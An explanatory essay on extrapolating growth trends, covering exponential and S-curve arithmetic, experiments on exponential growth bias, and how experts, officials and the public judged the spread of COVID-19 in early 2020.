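# Extrapolating technology trends and why forecasts of rapid change are often dismissed

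## Exponential growth, S-curves and what it means to extend a trend

Trend extrapolation forecasts a quantity by assuming that its past rate of change will continue. The best-known example in technology is Moore's law, which is used to predict future computer performance from the historical rate of improvement. Some other technologies, such as solar panels, have also improved by a fairly steady percentage each year, so forecasters can extend those curves too. Many people distrust such forecasts. Their distrust was mistaken for solar power and recent progress in artificial intelligence (AI), but justified for the confident AI predictions of the 1960s. Judging such a forecast requires a little arithmetic and attention to the factors it leaves out.

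### Adding and multiplying

A quantity grows linearly when it gains the same amount in every period. Its percentage growth shrinks over time, because the fixed gain is a smaller share of a rising total. World population has grown linearly for at least half a century, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The World’s Population Hasn’t Grown Exponentially for at Least Half a Century*.

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage in each period, so the increase keeps getting bigger. CEBM's *Exponential growth* (2020), a guide from the Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine in Oxford, uses the example of red kites in countryside with plenty of food, where twice as many breeding birds raise twice as many chicks. Exponential growth can also be slow, as in a savings account that pays 2% a year. Anything that grows exponentially has a fixed doubling time. For small growth rates,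 dividing 70 by the percentage gives the approximate doubling time, which is about 35 years for the savings account. The exact formula is ln 2 / ln(1 + r), where r is the growth per period written as a fraction and ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose a country has 1,000 cases of a disease and the number doubles every three days, or grows 26% a day. After 30 days it has doubled ten times, to about 1 million. Someone who saw 1,000 new cases in the first three days and expected another 1,000 every three days would predict 11,000. The count is only 32,000 on day 15, and half of the final million arrives in the last three days. People's guesses tend to be too close to the straight-line prediction, an error psychologists call exponential growth bias.

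The three-day figure is realistic. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, estimated that confirmed cases in European countries doubled every three days on average before restrictions took hold, with a range from 2.2 to 4.3 days. Differences within that range have large effects. In a month, 1,000 cases grow to about 126,000 if they double every 4.3 days, and to nearly 13 million if they double every 2.2 days. Errors in the starting count matter much less. If there were actually 2,000 cases on the first day, a three-day doubling time means that cases reach any given level three days sooner.

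On an ordinary chart, an exponential curve looks almost flat and then rises steeply, which makes it hard to see whether the growth is steady. A logarithmic scale gives equal distances to equal ratios, so the step from 10 to 100 is as tall as the step from 100 to 1,000. Every doubling then raises the line by the same distance, and because the doublings come at regular intervals, the curve becomes a straight line. If y = y₀ × 2^(t/T), where T is the doubling time, then log y = log y₀ + (log 2 / T) × t, so the slope of the line gives T. CEBM did this with the United Kingdom's confirmed COVID-19 cases, which rose from 11 on 23 February 2020 to 12,647 on 23 March. The natural logarithm of the total rose by 0.251 a day, which gives a doubling time of ln 2 / 0.251, or 2.76 days. Extending the trend then means extending the straight line. However, a logarithmic chart obscures absolute size, and a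 slowdown that would be dramatic on an ordinary chart can look slight.

### S-curves

Exponential growth eventually ends, as when an epidemic runs out of people to infect or a product runs out of buyers. This is usually modelled with an S-curve, also called a logistic curve or sigmoid, which looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. In the standard version, growth per unit of time equals k × (1 − y/L) × y, where y is the current level, k the initial growth rate and L the ceiling. While y is tiny compared with L, the term in brackets is very close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. At half the ceiling, the percentage growth rate is half its initial value. This is the turning point, after which the absolute increases get smaller.

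The table below shows how late an S-curve visibly departs from an exponential. If the exponential has reached x and the ceiling is 1,000, the S-curve has reached x/(1 + x/1000). The last column repeats the calculation for a ceiling of 10,000.

| Exponential path | S-curve with ceiling 1,000 | S-curve with ceiling 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 | 9.99 |
| 100 | 91 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 909 |
| 10,000 | 909 | 5,000 |

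In the first row, all three numbers agree to within about 1%, which is well within ordinary measurement error. By the second row, more than three doublings later, the lower S-curve is 9% below the exponential, a gap an observer might attribute to a temporary dip. After about three more doublings, it has reached only half the exponential value.

### Why the turning point is hard to call

The bend in an S-curve is hard to locate early, even with statistical fitting. In April 2020 the researcher Constance Crozier demonstrated this in an animation, which the blogger swyx later shared in *Constance Crozier*. She chose an S-curve, scattered points around it with random errors, and had a computer refit an S-curve as each point was added from left to right. The fits were very bad during the exponential phase and still wrong in the nearly straight middle stretch, even with more than 40 points. The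 fits matched the true curve only once the data had started to level off. Crozier's task was also easier than a real forecast, because she knew that her data came from an S-curve.

In *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, John D. Cook drew 16 noisy points from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 and used standard software to estimate the ceiling. When every point lay to the left of the midpoint, the software failed to produce an estimate, and adding more early points did not help. When the points extended some way past the midpoint, the estimates across repeated trials ranged from 0.83 to 1.70. When they extended further, the range narrowed to 0.90 to 1.18.

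The general explanation, from *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021), is that early data contain plenty of information about the force driving growth but very little about whatever will eventually slow it. Some S-curves are exactly exponential until they reach half their ceiling, so even unlimited, perfect measurements before that point could not reveal where the ceiling lies. Sandberg and colleagues also found that fits made before the turning point tend to place it too close to the present and to put the ceiling too low, at around twice the current level.

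Their main example is "peak oil". In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and later forecasters kept predicting an imminent peak while production continued to rise. The forecasters had good data and a sound reason to expect a limit, since the amount of oil is finite, but they still got the date wrong. Unaided judgement can err in the same way. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 blog post, describes United Nations projections for countries with falling birth rates, which repeatedly showed the decline about to flatten even as it continued at the same pace.

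Even when growth visibly slows, a peak may not be coming. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted an epidemic model to Spanish COVID-19 data up to 29 March 2020, about two weeks into the national lockdown. Growth was already slowing, but the model gave only a 26% probability that the measures in force would produce a peak, because growth can also slow from one exponential rate to a lower one and continue. The peak came around 18 April, after the government had tightened the lockdown. The range of possible futures remained wide even when they used simulated data without errors. Turning points are much easier to identify in hindsight. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak*, an analysis of the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto, could identify them between five and ten days after they had happened.

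Cook points out that it would still be naive to expect exponential growth to continue forever just because the data so far fit an exponential. Knowledge from outside the data series can help show where growth will stop. For example, according to Astral Codex Ten, the airspeed record rose through several generations of engine, each of which improved until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it. The record then stopped at about 3,500 km/h, when the last type of engine hit its limit and nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor. An engineer could have calculated that limit and an economist could have guessed that demand would be lacking, but neither could have learned this from the rising curve. This history also shows that a long trend can consist of several successive S-curves, so it can continue after one method reaches its limit.

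Astral Codex Ten suggests falling back on Lindy's law when nobody understands the causes of a trend. This rule of thumb says that a process will last about as long again as it already has. In its usual mathematical form, a trend that has run for A years has a probability of s/(A + s) of ending within the next s years. A ten-year-old trend has a 9% chance of ending in the coming year and a 50% chance of ending within ten. This is a weak guide, because it assumes we observe the trend at a random point in its course, and people often start watching a trend only once it has become conspicuous. Sandberg and colleagues accept this kind of reasoning about time, with caution, but warn against applying it to levels, because an S-curve spends most of its time near zero or near its ceiling and is least likely to be found halfway up.

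### What an extrapolation assumes

Extending a trend assumes, as Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos put it in the textbook chapter *What can be forecast?*, that the way things are changing will continue, not that the world will stand still. This is still a strong assumption, and Spyros Makridakis complained in *Forecasting accuracy and the assumption of constancy* (1981) that forecasters tend to forget it or leave it unstated. The assumption has at least three parts.

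Extending a trend requires a measure that keeps the same meaning over time. Pellis and colleagues note that the doubling time of an epidemic will still be correct if health authorities miss the same share of cases every week. But if they change how much they test, the case count changes for reasons unrelated to the disease. A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which AI systems are scored, has a related weakness because scores cannot rise above 100%, however much the systems improve.

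The causes of a trend also have to keep operating. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) warns that extrapolation becomes less reliable when the forces behind a trend change substantially. For a technology, those forces usually include money and research effort, which people can withdraw. Sometimes the forecast changes the causes. In March 2020, four more doublings would have given British hospitals more COVID-19 patients than beds. The country took action and the growth stopped. Sandberg and colleagues would count a gloomy forecast as a success if people acted on it and so prevented the predicted outcome, though this makes the forecaster's record hard to score.

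Finally, extending a trend assumes that no limit is close. This assumption is the hardest to check from the data, for the reasons above, and much of the disagreement over particular trends is about whether it holds.

### Base rates, superforecasters, and capability versus effect

Another way to start a forecast is with the base rate, which is how often events of the same kind have happened before. Econlib's *outside first* (2015) quotes an example from *Superforecasting*, a book by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner. Asked whether a particular American family owns a pet, a good forecaster starts with the share of American households that do, about 62%, and only then considers what is special about this family. With new technologies, it is hard to choose which past events to count. Someone forecasting a fast-improving machine could look at how often steady trends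 have lasted another five years, or at how often promises of a revolution have come true, and the two base rates may support opposite forecasts.

The term "superforecaster" comes from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. They gave the name to the most successful 2%, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that superforecasters placed together in elite teams stayed accurate over hundreds of questions and two years running. If their earlier success had been only luck, their accuracy would have fallen back towards the average. AI Impacts describes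 the questions as mostly about geopolitical events more than a month and less than a year away. Success on such questions is evidence of good judgement, but it is less clear how far that skill carries over to forecasting the course of a technology over a decade.

Technology forecasts also need to distinguish capability, what a technology can do, from effect, what its use has changed in the world. Goldenberg (2019), in *S-Curves for Trend Forecasting*, similarly separates the S-curve of a technology's improvement from that of its spread. Different feedback loops drive the two curves and different constraints stop them, so one can level off while the other climbs. Phones can keep improving after nearly everyone has one, and a machine can perform well in tests for years before many organisations find a use for it.

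### Three ways to dismiss a forecast

People who reject an extrapolation may be objecting to different things. Some reject the claim that the curve will continue. The slogan "all exponentials eventually become sigmoids", which Astral Codex Ten calls an annoying talking point about AI, is one such objection. It is true, but it gives no date for the slowdown. A critic who names the limit, or the cause of growth that is about to fail, has a much stronger case.

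Others accept the curve but doubt that it matters. They may think the measure has little to do with anything people care about, or that capability will grow much faster than its practical effects. Settling this disagreement takes evidence about what happens when people use the technology, not more data points on the same curve.

Critics may also doubt the forecaster, who may be selling something, lack the relevant training or have a history of false alarms. swyx mocks writers of "hypey essays" about exponentials, who move on to other subjects once the growth levels off. A track record is legitimate evidence of how far to trust a forecaster's judgement, especially for readers who cannot check the data themselves, but it does not affect the process being forecast. Critics often mix doubts about the forecaster, the curve and its importance. A critic who turns out to be wrong about the curve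 can still dispute its importance, which makes it hard to say afterwards what the critic got wrong.

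## Experiments on how people judge exponential growth

Some people may reject a forecast simply because its figures look absurdly high. Experiments since the 1970s make this plausible, because they show that most people guess far too low when they estimate by intuition where an exponentially growing quantity will end up. Psychologists and economists have measured this error and tried several ways of reducing it, mostly in tasks about number series and disease outbreaks.

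### The first experiments

In the classic experiment, published in 1975, W. A. Wagenaar and S. D. Sagaria showed people five successive values of a growing quantity, such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked them to continue the series. Each number in this example is about 2.7 times the one before. Timmers and Wagenaar (1977) point out in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* that if the numbers are yearly totals, the total five years later will be 22,026.

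Participants' estimates fell far short of such figures in a regular pattern. Wagenaar and Timmers, in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (1978), describe this pattern with a simple model. People correctly multiply by a constant factor at each step, but their factor is much too small. If the true factor is e^b, where e is about 2.718 and b sets the speed of growth, people behave as if it were α × e^(βb). Here α is a general readiness to name large numbers, and it was 1 or slightly more. β is the share of the exponent that people take into account, and it was typically below 0.2. In the example above, b is 1, so someone with an α of 1 and a β of 0.2 would multiply by only 1.22 each year and expect a total of about 400 after five years, less than a fiftieth of the correct figure.

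Wagenaar and Timmers divided extrapolation into finding the rule behind the numbers and then applying it. They attributed most of the error to the first stage, because people who worked forward year by year did no better than people who made one large leap. To test whether more data would help, they gave 128 psychology students in Leiden three, five or seven points along the same stretch of curve, with 20 seconds for each problem. The extra points made the estimates lower and less accurate. Estimates based on three points were about three times as high as those based on seven. Wagenaar and Timmers suggested that people judge growth from the differences between the first few neighbouring numbers, which shrink when more points fill the same stretch. Even the students with three points showed almost no sensitivity to the speed of growth and were just more willing to give a large number.

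People also made better estimates from tables than from graphs, and from falling series than from rising ones. Wagenaar and Timmers also ran experiments with duckweed spreading over a pond, which is easier to picture than a column of figures. People still underestimated the growth, and extra observations again made their estimates worse.

Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, reviewed a seminal early study of how lay people extrapolate exponential growth and judged it "seriously flawed", although researchers cite it more and more. However, the evidence for the bias no longer depends on any one experiment. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, asked 521 people to extend straight and exponential trends in scatterplots. Participants extended the straight trends precisely and with little bias, so a general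 inability to extrapolate does not explain their trouble with exponential trends.

### Overconfidence and mathematical training

The economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman, who studied exponential growth bias in household finance, defined it as people's "pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions" when judging them by intuition. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* (Berg, Lungu and colleagues, 2022) uses this definition in its review of research on epidemics. "Linearize" slightly overstates the error, because Wagenaar's participants did multiply, but by too little.

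People also misjudge how accurate their estimates are. The economists Matthew Levy and Joshua Tasoff found that overconfidence was common, and that people who consistently assumed linear growth were especially sure of their wrong answers. Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, paid participants according to their performance, but the participants still strongly overestimated their accuracy. The researchers also sold help with the arithmetic, which can correct slips in multiplication but is of little use to someone who has misunderstood the problem. The amount people were willing to pay had little to do with how much the help would improve their answers.

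The evidence on mathematical training is mixed. Wagenaar and Sagaria found that neither mathematical sophistication nor experience with growth processes reduced the bias, while Ciccione and colleagues found that people with more mathematical knowledge made smaller errors. Both studies relied on participants' reports of their own backgrounds. In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023) instead compared students of foreign languages and computer science in Vilnius. The computer science students were more confident and found the questions easier, but they did not answer them significantly better. They did learn more from a short lesson afterwards, so training may help people correct the error even if it does not prevent it.

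### Estimating infections in 2020

During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers could study how people judged an exponential process they cared about. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, ran three online studies with Americans in the second half of March 2020, when recorded cases were doubling about every three days. In the first, participants guessed the national case total for each of the previous five days. Their average guesses rose almost in a straight line, were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and understated the growth over the period by 45.7%. Conservatives understated it more than liberals did. Some of the error may have come from not following the news, since the questions were about the recent past.

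In the second study, Lammers and colleagues warned one group that many people wrongly picture steady growth, and told them that American cases kept doubling every three days. This group's guesses were closer to the real curve than a control group's, and it supported social distancing more. In the third study, participants forecast the total 15 days ahead. The researchers gave all participants the current total and the doubling time, but had one group first estimate the totals after 3, 6, 9 and 12 days. That group's final estimates were on average 173% higher than those of participants who estimated only the day-15 total, and it also supported restrictions more. If the instructions had no effect on opinion, differences in support as large as these would have arisen by chance about 2% of the time in each study.

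Intermediate steps had not helped Wagenaar's participants, probably because they had to work out the growth factor themselves and repeated the same wrong factor at every step. The Americans already knew the factor, and each of their steps was a single doubling. They had trouble with the second stage, applying a known rule several times.

Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, repeated the third study in November 2020 with 128 German students, 124 of whom gave usable answers. They expected less bias in this group because most of the students had recently left school and politicians had been warning of exponential growth for months. The students were told that the United States had about 25,000 confirmed infections on 22 March and 50,000 on 25 March, and had to estimate the number on 9 April without a calculator. Half of them also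 received a hint to double the number every three days and space to write down the intermediate totals. The average estimate in this half was 142% higher than in the other. The bias was about as strong as in the American study, so months of hearing the phrase "exponential growth" had apparently done little to reduce it. They concede that the hint may have worked by revealing that the growth was exponential.

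They also re-examined the American data and concluded that about 10–15% of those participants had probably not read the questions properly or had clicked at random. Random answers pushed the average estimate up here, rather than just adding noise as they normally would.

The effect on opinions is less certain than the effect on estimates. The German students who received the lesson rated contact restrictions about 0.8 points higher on a ten-point scale. Their views on closing restaurants, compulsory masks and part-time school attendance did not differ significantly from the other students' views. With four independent tests, the chance that at least one passes the usual 5% threshold by luck is 19%, so a single positive result would be weak evidence by itself. This result is stronger evidence because Lammers and colleagues had already found a similar effect.

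Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar (2020), in *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures*, set a task closer to real forecasting. They showed 334 people in 43 countries three weekly totals of COVID-19 cases from unnamed countries, without stating a doubling time or any other rule, and paid them extra for accurate predictions of the next two weeks. Measured on a logarithmic scale, the median participant missed 42% of the growth in the first week and 46% of the growth over both weeks. In the later phase of the outbreaks, the actual totals for the two weeks averaged 17,450 and 55,934, while the median predictions were 9,500 and 18,000. The predictions curved upwards, but much less than the real data.

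People underestimated growth more in countries with larger outbreaks. The median participant missed 35% of the growth in countries with fewer than 100 cases and 57% in countries with 1,000 or more. Banerjee and colleagues found this perplexing and wondered whether hope or optimism was responsible. Alternatively, people already living under restrictions may have expected restrictions to work elsewhere too, in which case part of the apparent misperception was a belief that growth would slow. People with a larger bias also reported taking fewer precautions, but this correlation cannot show that the bias was the cause.

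### Growth rates, doubling times and dates

Wording can greatly change the size of the error. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) presented 459 students in non-scientific, non-technical subjects at Swiss universities with an imaginary country that had 974 infections. Without countermeasures, cases grow by 26% a day and reach about 1 million in 30 days. Countermeasures reduce the growth to 9% a day, which results in 13,000 cases after 30 days and delays the millionth case by 50 days.

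Schonger and Sele gave some students these daily growth rates and others the equivalent doubling times of three and eight days. They also asked some students how many cases the countermeasures would prevent in 30 days, and others how much time the countermeasures would gain before the country reached 1 million cases.

| Wording of the question | Median answer | Correct answer | Share who underestimated the benefit |
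|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rates, cases avoided | 8,600 cases | 986,000 cases | 94% |
| Doubling times, cases avoided | 82,000 cases | 984,000 cases | 87% |
| Growth rates, time gained | 60 days | 50 days | 44% |
| Doubling times, time gained | 50 days | 50 days | 36% |

Questions about time are easier because each doubling adds the same amount of time. Going from 974 cases to 1 million takes about ten doublings, which means 30 days at three days each or 80 days at eight days each. The median student who saw doubling times gave these two answers. When students were asked instead how many cases there would be after 30 days of unchecked growth, the median answer was 256,000 if the question gave the doubling time and only 15,000 if it gave the growth rate.

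Many students' answers were inconsistent. The number of cases avoided should equal the difference between the totals with and without countermeasures. Among students who answered the question about avoided cases first, 66% of those given growth rates and 76% of those given doubling times estimated a number smaller than the difference between their own two totals. People may therefore undervalue a change in the growth rate even more than their misjudgement of growth would suggest.

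Schonger and Sele also asked the students how they thought other participants had done. Of those estimating case numbers, 83% of the growth-rate group and 91% of the doubling-time group believed that others had guessed too low, and most of them had also guessed too low.

### Linear and logarithmic graphs

Exponential growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and people are good at extending straight lines, so a logarithmic scale should help them predict it. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, an experiment with 122 participants, predictions from linear graphs were far too low, especially for more advanced epidemics, while predictions from logarithmic graphs came close to the correct values. However, other researchers had found that logarithmic graphs confused people.

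Melnik-Leroy and colleagues suspected that the answer depended on the task. They showed 95 students a graph of invented daily cases in Spain, the Czech Republic and Finland, with either a linear or a logarithmic scale. With the logarithmic scale, 42% of students read a value correctly, compared with 86% with the linear scale. A typical mistake was to read a point halfway between the marks for 100 and 1,000 as 500, when its value was about 300.

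The result was reversed for predictions. When students were asked whether the Czech outbreak would develop like the large Spanish one or the small Finnish one, 96% of those with the logarithmic graph answered correctly, compared with 60% of those with the linear graph. When they had to give a figure for a later day, students with the linear graph guessed too low and students with the logarithmic graph guessed too high. Ciccione and colleagues had also seen overestimates on logarithmic scales when the data contained no random scatter. A logarithmic chart can therefore replace underestimates with overestimates, which matters for technology because people who extrapolate trends often present them on such charts.

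Answers improved after two slides of explanation. On the last question, where the correct figure was 640, the language students' average estimate with the linear graph rose from 282 to 406 and the computer science students' from 414 to 615. But every student received the lesson, saw the same questions twice and had extra labels and gridlines the second time, so it is hard to say how much the explanation contributed. Banerjee and colleagues reduced errors more simply, by showing people the weekly totals as plain numbers instead of on a graph, which is in line with Timmers and Wagenaar's finding about tables.

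### How far the bias explains scepticism about technology

None of these experiments tested the bias on a technology trend, so applying the results to computers or solar panels is an argument by analogy. Wagenaar and Timmers mentioned pollution, inflation and energy consumption in their instructions, but the problems were just series of numbers.

If the analogy holds, the size of the error should depend on how many doublings a forecast covers. In Schonger and Sele's slower outbreak, cases grow about 13-fold in 30 days. The median answer was 5,000 cases when growth was given as a rate and 15,000 when it was given as a doubling time, while the correct figure was 13,000. The errors were much larger for the faster outbreak, in which cases grow a thousandfold. Schonger and Sele stress in *Intuition and exponential growth* (2021) that the bias is more common when growth is faster. A technology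 that improves by 30% a year also improves about 13-fold in ten years, so people might judge a decade of moderate improvement fairly well but badly misjudge something that doubles every few months.

Forecasting technology also requires judging whether growth will continue, which most of the experiments leave out. Wagenaar and Timmers told their students to assume that the process "goes on uninhibited", and Schonger and Sele stated the growth rate. In technology, whether growth will continue is often the main point in dispute, and neither skill at arithmetic nor, as Sandberg and colleagues showed, good data on past growth can settle it. In the German experiment, the correct answer was 1.6 million, which is five doublings from 50,000. The recorded American total on 9 April 2020 was below half a million because growth had slowed, so a student who wrongly answered 500,000 would have been close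 to the real figure.

Low guesses may reflect a sensible habit. Harvey and Reimers (2012), in *Trend Damping*, consider whether people flatten trends because they have adapted to an environment in which growth often levels off. This could explain some of the low predictions that Banerjee and colleagues recorded, since their participants were free to expect a slowdown. It explains the Swiss results less well. Students who expected the outbreak to slow should have given answers that reflected this whether they were asked about cases or time, yet the error in the median answer almost disappeared when Schonger and Sele asked about time. At least part of the bias is a failure to work out what a given growth rate implies.

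This failure does not by itself explain why people dismiss forecasts. People are usually told a forecast's final figure, so they do not have to calculate anything. The bias would matter if they compared that figure with their own intuitive estimate and concluded that the forecaster was exaggerating. The social distancing experiments come closest to testing this, and they suggest that correcting people's estimates changes their opinions somewhat.

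Asking a sceptic what the quantity would be in ten years if the trend continued can show whether the bias is at work in a dispute. An answer that is far too low suggests the error found in the experiments, and stating the forecast as a doubling time or a date may help. A sceptic who gives the right figure and still expects less is disputing whether the trend will last. Specialists who work with spreadsheets are more likely to calculate correctly and doubt the trend itself, although the Vilnius results suggest that technical training gives little protection against the bias when they judge a graph at a glance.

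## The first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic

Researchers who study how people judge growth usually tell participants that the growth will continue. In early 2020, people had to judge for themselves how fast a new virus was spreading and whether anything would stop it, using case counts that missed most infections. Several governments that played down the danger in January and February imposed lockdowns in March.

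### The case counts

The World Health Organization (WHO) knew of 282 confirmed cases in four countries on 20 January 2020, according to the Health Foundation's *WHO reports first cases of 'novel coronavirus' outside China*. WHO's *Novel Coronavirus (2019-nCoV) Situation Report* (2020) reported 581 cases three days later, ten of them outside China. The table below continues with the same series, which WHO renamed *Coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19) Situation Report* in February. The last column compares each row with the one before.

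| Report | Cases in China | Cases outside China | Doubling time outside China |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO, 30 January | 7,736 | 82 | |
| WHO, 4 February | 20,471 | 159 | 5.2 days |
| WHO, 13 February | 46,550 | 447 | 6.0 days |
| WHO, 24 February | 77,262 | 2,069 | 5.0 days |
| WHO, 28 February | 78,961 | 4,691 | 3.4 days |
| WHO, 9 March | 80,904 | 28,673 | 3.8 days |

China closed off Wuhan, the city where the outbreak began, on 23 January, and the Chinese case total then followed an S-curve. It rose by only 5% between 24 February and 9 March, while the total for the rest of the world grew nearly 14-fold. The worldwide total rose by 38% in those two weeks, which corresponds to a doubling time of about a month. Because most of the cases were in China, the worldwide figure obscured the exponential growth elsewhere.

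Between 30 January and 13 February, cases outside China doubled every 5.7 days. A forecaster who assumed on 13 February that this doubling would continue would have predicted about 9,200 cases on 9 March, while one who expected the same number of new cases each day would have predicted 1,100. The exponential forecast was much closer but still too low by a factor of three, because recorded growth sped up.

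There were good reasons not to trust this curve in mid-February. WHO had counted only six new cases outside China in the previous day. It also reported, in a text reproduced by SciTechDaily, that 170 of the patients outside China had travelled there, and that 151 of these had apparently not passed the virus on. Growth in a count made up largely of travellers depends on how many people arrive from China, so travel restrictions could have ended it. By 28 February these reasons were much weaker, because the virus had reached 51 other countries, which were reporting three times as many new cases a day as China.

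### What officials and politicians said

WHO became more alarmed in stages. Michigan Public's collection of dated quotations, *On 3/11/20, WHO declared a pandemic* (2023), reports that on 14 January WHO official Maria Van Kerkhove told Reuters there was clearly no sustained spread between people. In a timeline published that April, WHO (2020) said its technical lead had also warned that day of a possible wider outbreak. WHO's emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January and could not agree whether the outbreak was an international emergency, but a week later it agreed that it was. On 28 February WHO raised its assessment of the global risk from "high" to "very high".

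WHO called COVID-19 a pandemic on 11 March, 41 days after the emergency declaration. In the speech announcing it, Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus said that cases outside China had increased 13-fold in two weeks (WHO, 2020). UN News' *Pandemic alert should be trigger for countries to do more against COVID-19* reported that he also saw reason for hope because about 90% of cases were in just four countries.

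American officials contradicted one another. President Donald Trump said on 22 January that the virus was "totally under control". On 30 January Robert Redfield, head of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), called the immediate risk to the public low. But on 3 February Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious-disease specialist, described the daily increase in cases as a very steep slope, and on 25 February Nancy Messonnier of the CDC warned that schools and workplaces might have to close. Michigan Public quotes Trump promising on 10 March that the virus would go away. He declared a national emergency three days later, and by the end of the month his administration's scientists projected up to 240,000 deaths.

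In Britain, SPI-M-O's *Consensus statement on 2019 novel coronavirus* (2020), written by the government's epidemic modellers and dated 3 February, covered the doubling time and a reasonable worst case. That day Prime Minister Boris Johnson warned in a speech that panic over the virus could do "real and unnecessary economic damage". BBC News' *February warning Covid could swamp NHS, inquiry told* reports that Graham Medley, one of the government's senior modellers, later testified that it was clear in February that the health service would be overwhelmed. According to The Doctor, a British Medical Association magazine, Johnson did not chair a meeting of the government's emergency committee until 2 March. The next day he said he was still shaking hands, including at a hospital with coronavirus patients. On 16 March his government advised people to keep their distance, and on 23 March it ordered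 a lockdown.

British advisers had also underestimated the speed of the epidemic. On 18 March the chief medical officer told Johnson that London's intensive care beds would be full in 15 days if numbers doubled every five to six days, according to evidence published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). COVID-19 patients occupied just over 100 of London's 800 intensive care beds, so filling the beds would take about three doublings. Pellis and colleagues later estimated that cases in Europe were doubling every three days, and at that rate the beds would have filled in about nine days.

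Accounts differ on when the advisers noticed this. Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, told MPs in 2020 that the advice had changed in mid-March because modellers saw that the doubling time was down to three days. The blogger julesandjames (2023) objects in *Vallance vs Vallance vs SAGE* that documents from the time do not support this account. In a letter to the Inquiry, julesandjames argued that a change from five days to three would have made the problem far more urgent and led to an abrupt change of policy. The paper of 18 March supports the objection, but it was a briefing for the prime minister and may have lagged behind what the modellers knew.

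### Early warnings

The Wuhan ophthalmologist Li Wenliang was among the first to raise the alarm. The authorities reprimanded him and made him sign a statement that he had spread a rumour. He died of COVID-19 on 7 February.

In the United States, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm and the writer Mark Olshaker published a warning in the *New York Times* on 24 February. CIDRAP (2020), the research centre that Osterholm directs, quotes them as saying that the virus spread through the air like influenza and that people could pass it on before they felt ill. This gave reason to doubt that health authorities could contain it as they had contained SARS in 2003, because by the time they isolated people with symptoms, it would be too late. Early in March, The Washington Post's *How bad will the coronavirus outbreak get in the U.S.?* (2020) reported specialists' projections of a pandemic possibly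 on the scale of the 1957 influenza.

Some people outside the profession also extrapolated from the growth in cases. On 28 February, the blogger Jacob Falkovich (2020) published *Seeing the Smoke*, which urged readers to prepare for a pandemic. It appeared on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in improving their reasoning, who often call themselves rationalists. Falkovich wrote that he had no expertise in viral diseases and no special information. He pointed out that cases outside China were doubling every five days and ridiculed journalists who compared the virus with the yearly toll of seasonal flu. They were comparing a fairly stable yearly total with a number that was still doubling. On 17 February, he had sold 10% of his shares and started buying respirators and beans.

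His doubling time fits WHO's figures, which give a doubling time of 5.4 days from 30 January to 24 February. He was less careful about China, where he said cases had grown by 60% a day to reach 17,000 on 2 February. WHO's count for 20 January implies growth of about 37% a day to that total.

Falkovich gave examples of complacent reporting, such as a Vox article of 13 February that mocked people in Silicon Valley for worrying. However, a LessWrong user who later reviewed that month's *New York Times* found that its coverage was not uniformly complacent. One article on 2 February reported that the outbreak looked increasingly like a pandemic, though it was easy to miss among 85 pieces that week, most of them about individual cases and events. By the last week of February, many articles said that a pandemic was coming. The reviewer concluded that Falkovich's post roughly matched the newspaper's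 coverage at the time. Falkovich was more clearly ahead of others in selling his shares, since most of the fall in American share prices came afterwards.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021) surveyed 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public, almost all between 7 and 12 April 2020. Participants estimated four figures for the end of the year and gave, for each, a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true figure. The table shows the median estimates and, in brackets, the share of people whose range contained the outcome. The "numerate public" is the quarter of the public sample that did best on a numeracy test.

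| Question | Outcome | Experts | Numerate public | Whole public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths in 2020 | 75,346 | 30,000 (36%) | 25,000 (16%) | 20,000 (10%) |
| UK infections in 2020 | 6.4 million | 4 million (40%) | 800,000 (12%) | 250,000 (8%) |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 (42%) | 30 (10%) | 50 (10%) |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 (57%) | 30 (27%) | 40 (20%) |

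If people had judged their uncertainty correctly, about 75% of the ranges would have contained the outcome. The experts fell well short of this, and the public did much worse. The median member of the public thought the disease was several times deadlier than it was but would infect only a twenty-fifth as many people as it did. Some may have had confirmed cases in mind, which were far fewer than infections. The number of infections is also uncertain, because Recchia and colleagues calculated it from deaths and an estimated fatality rate.

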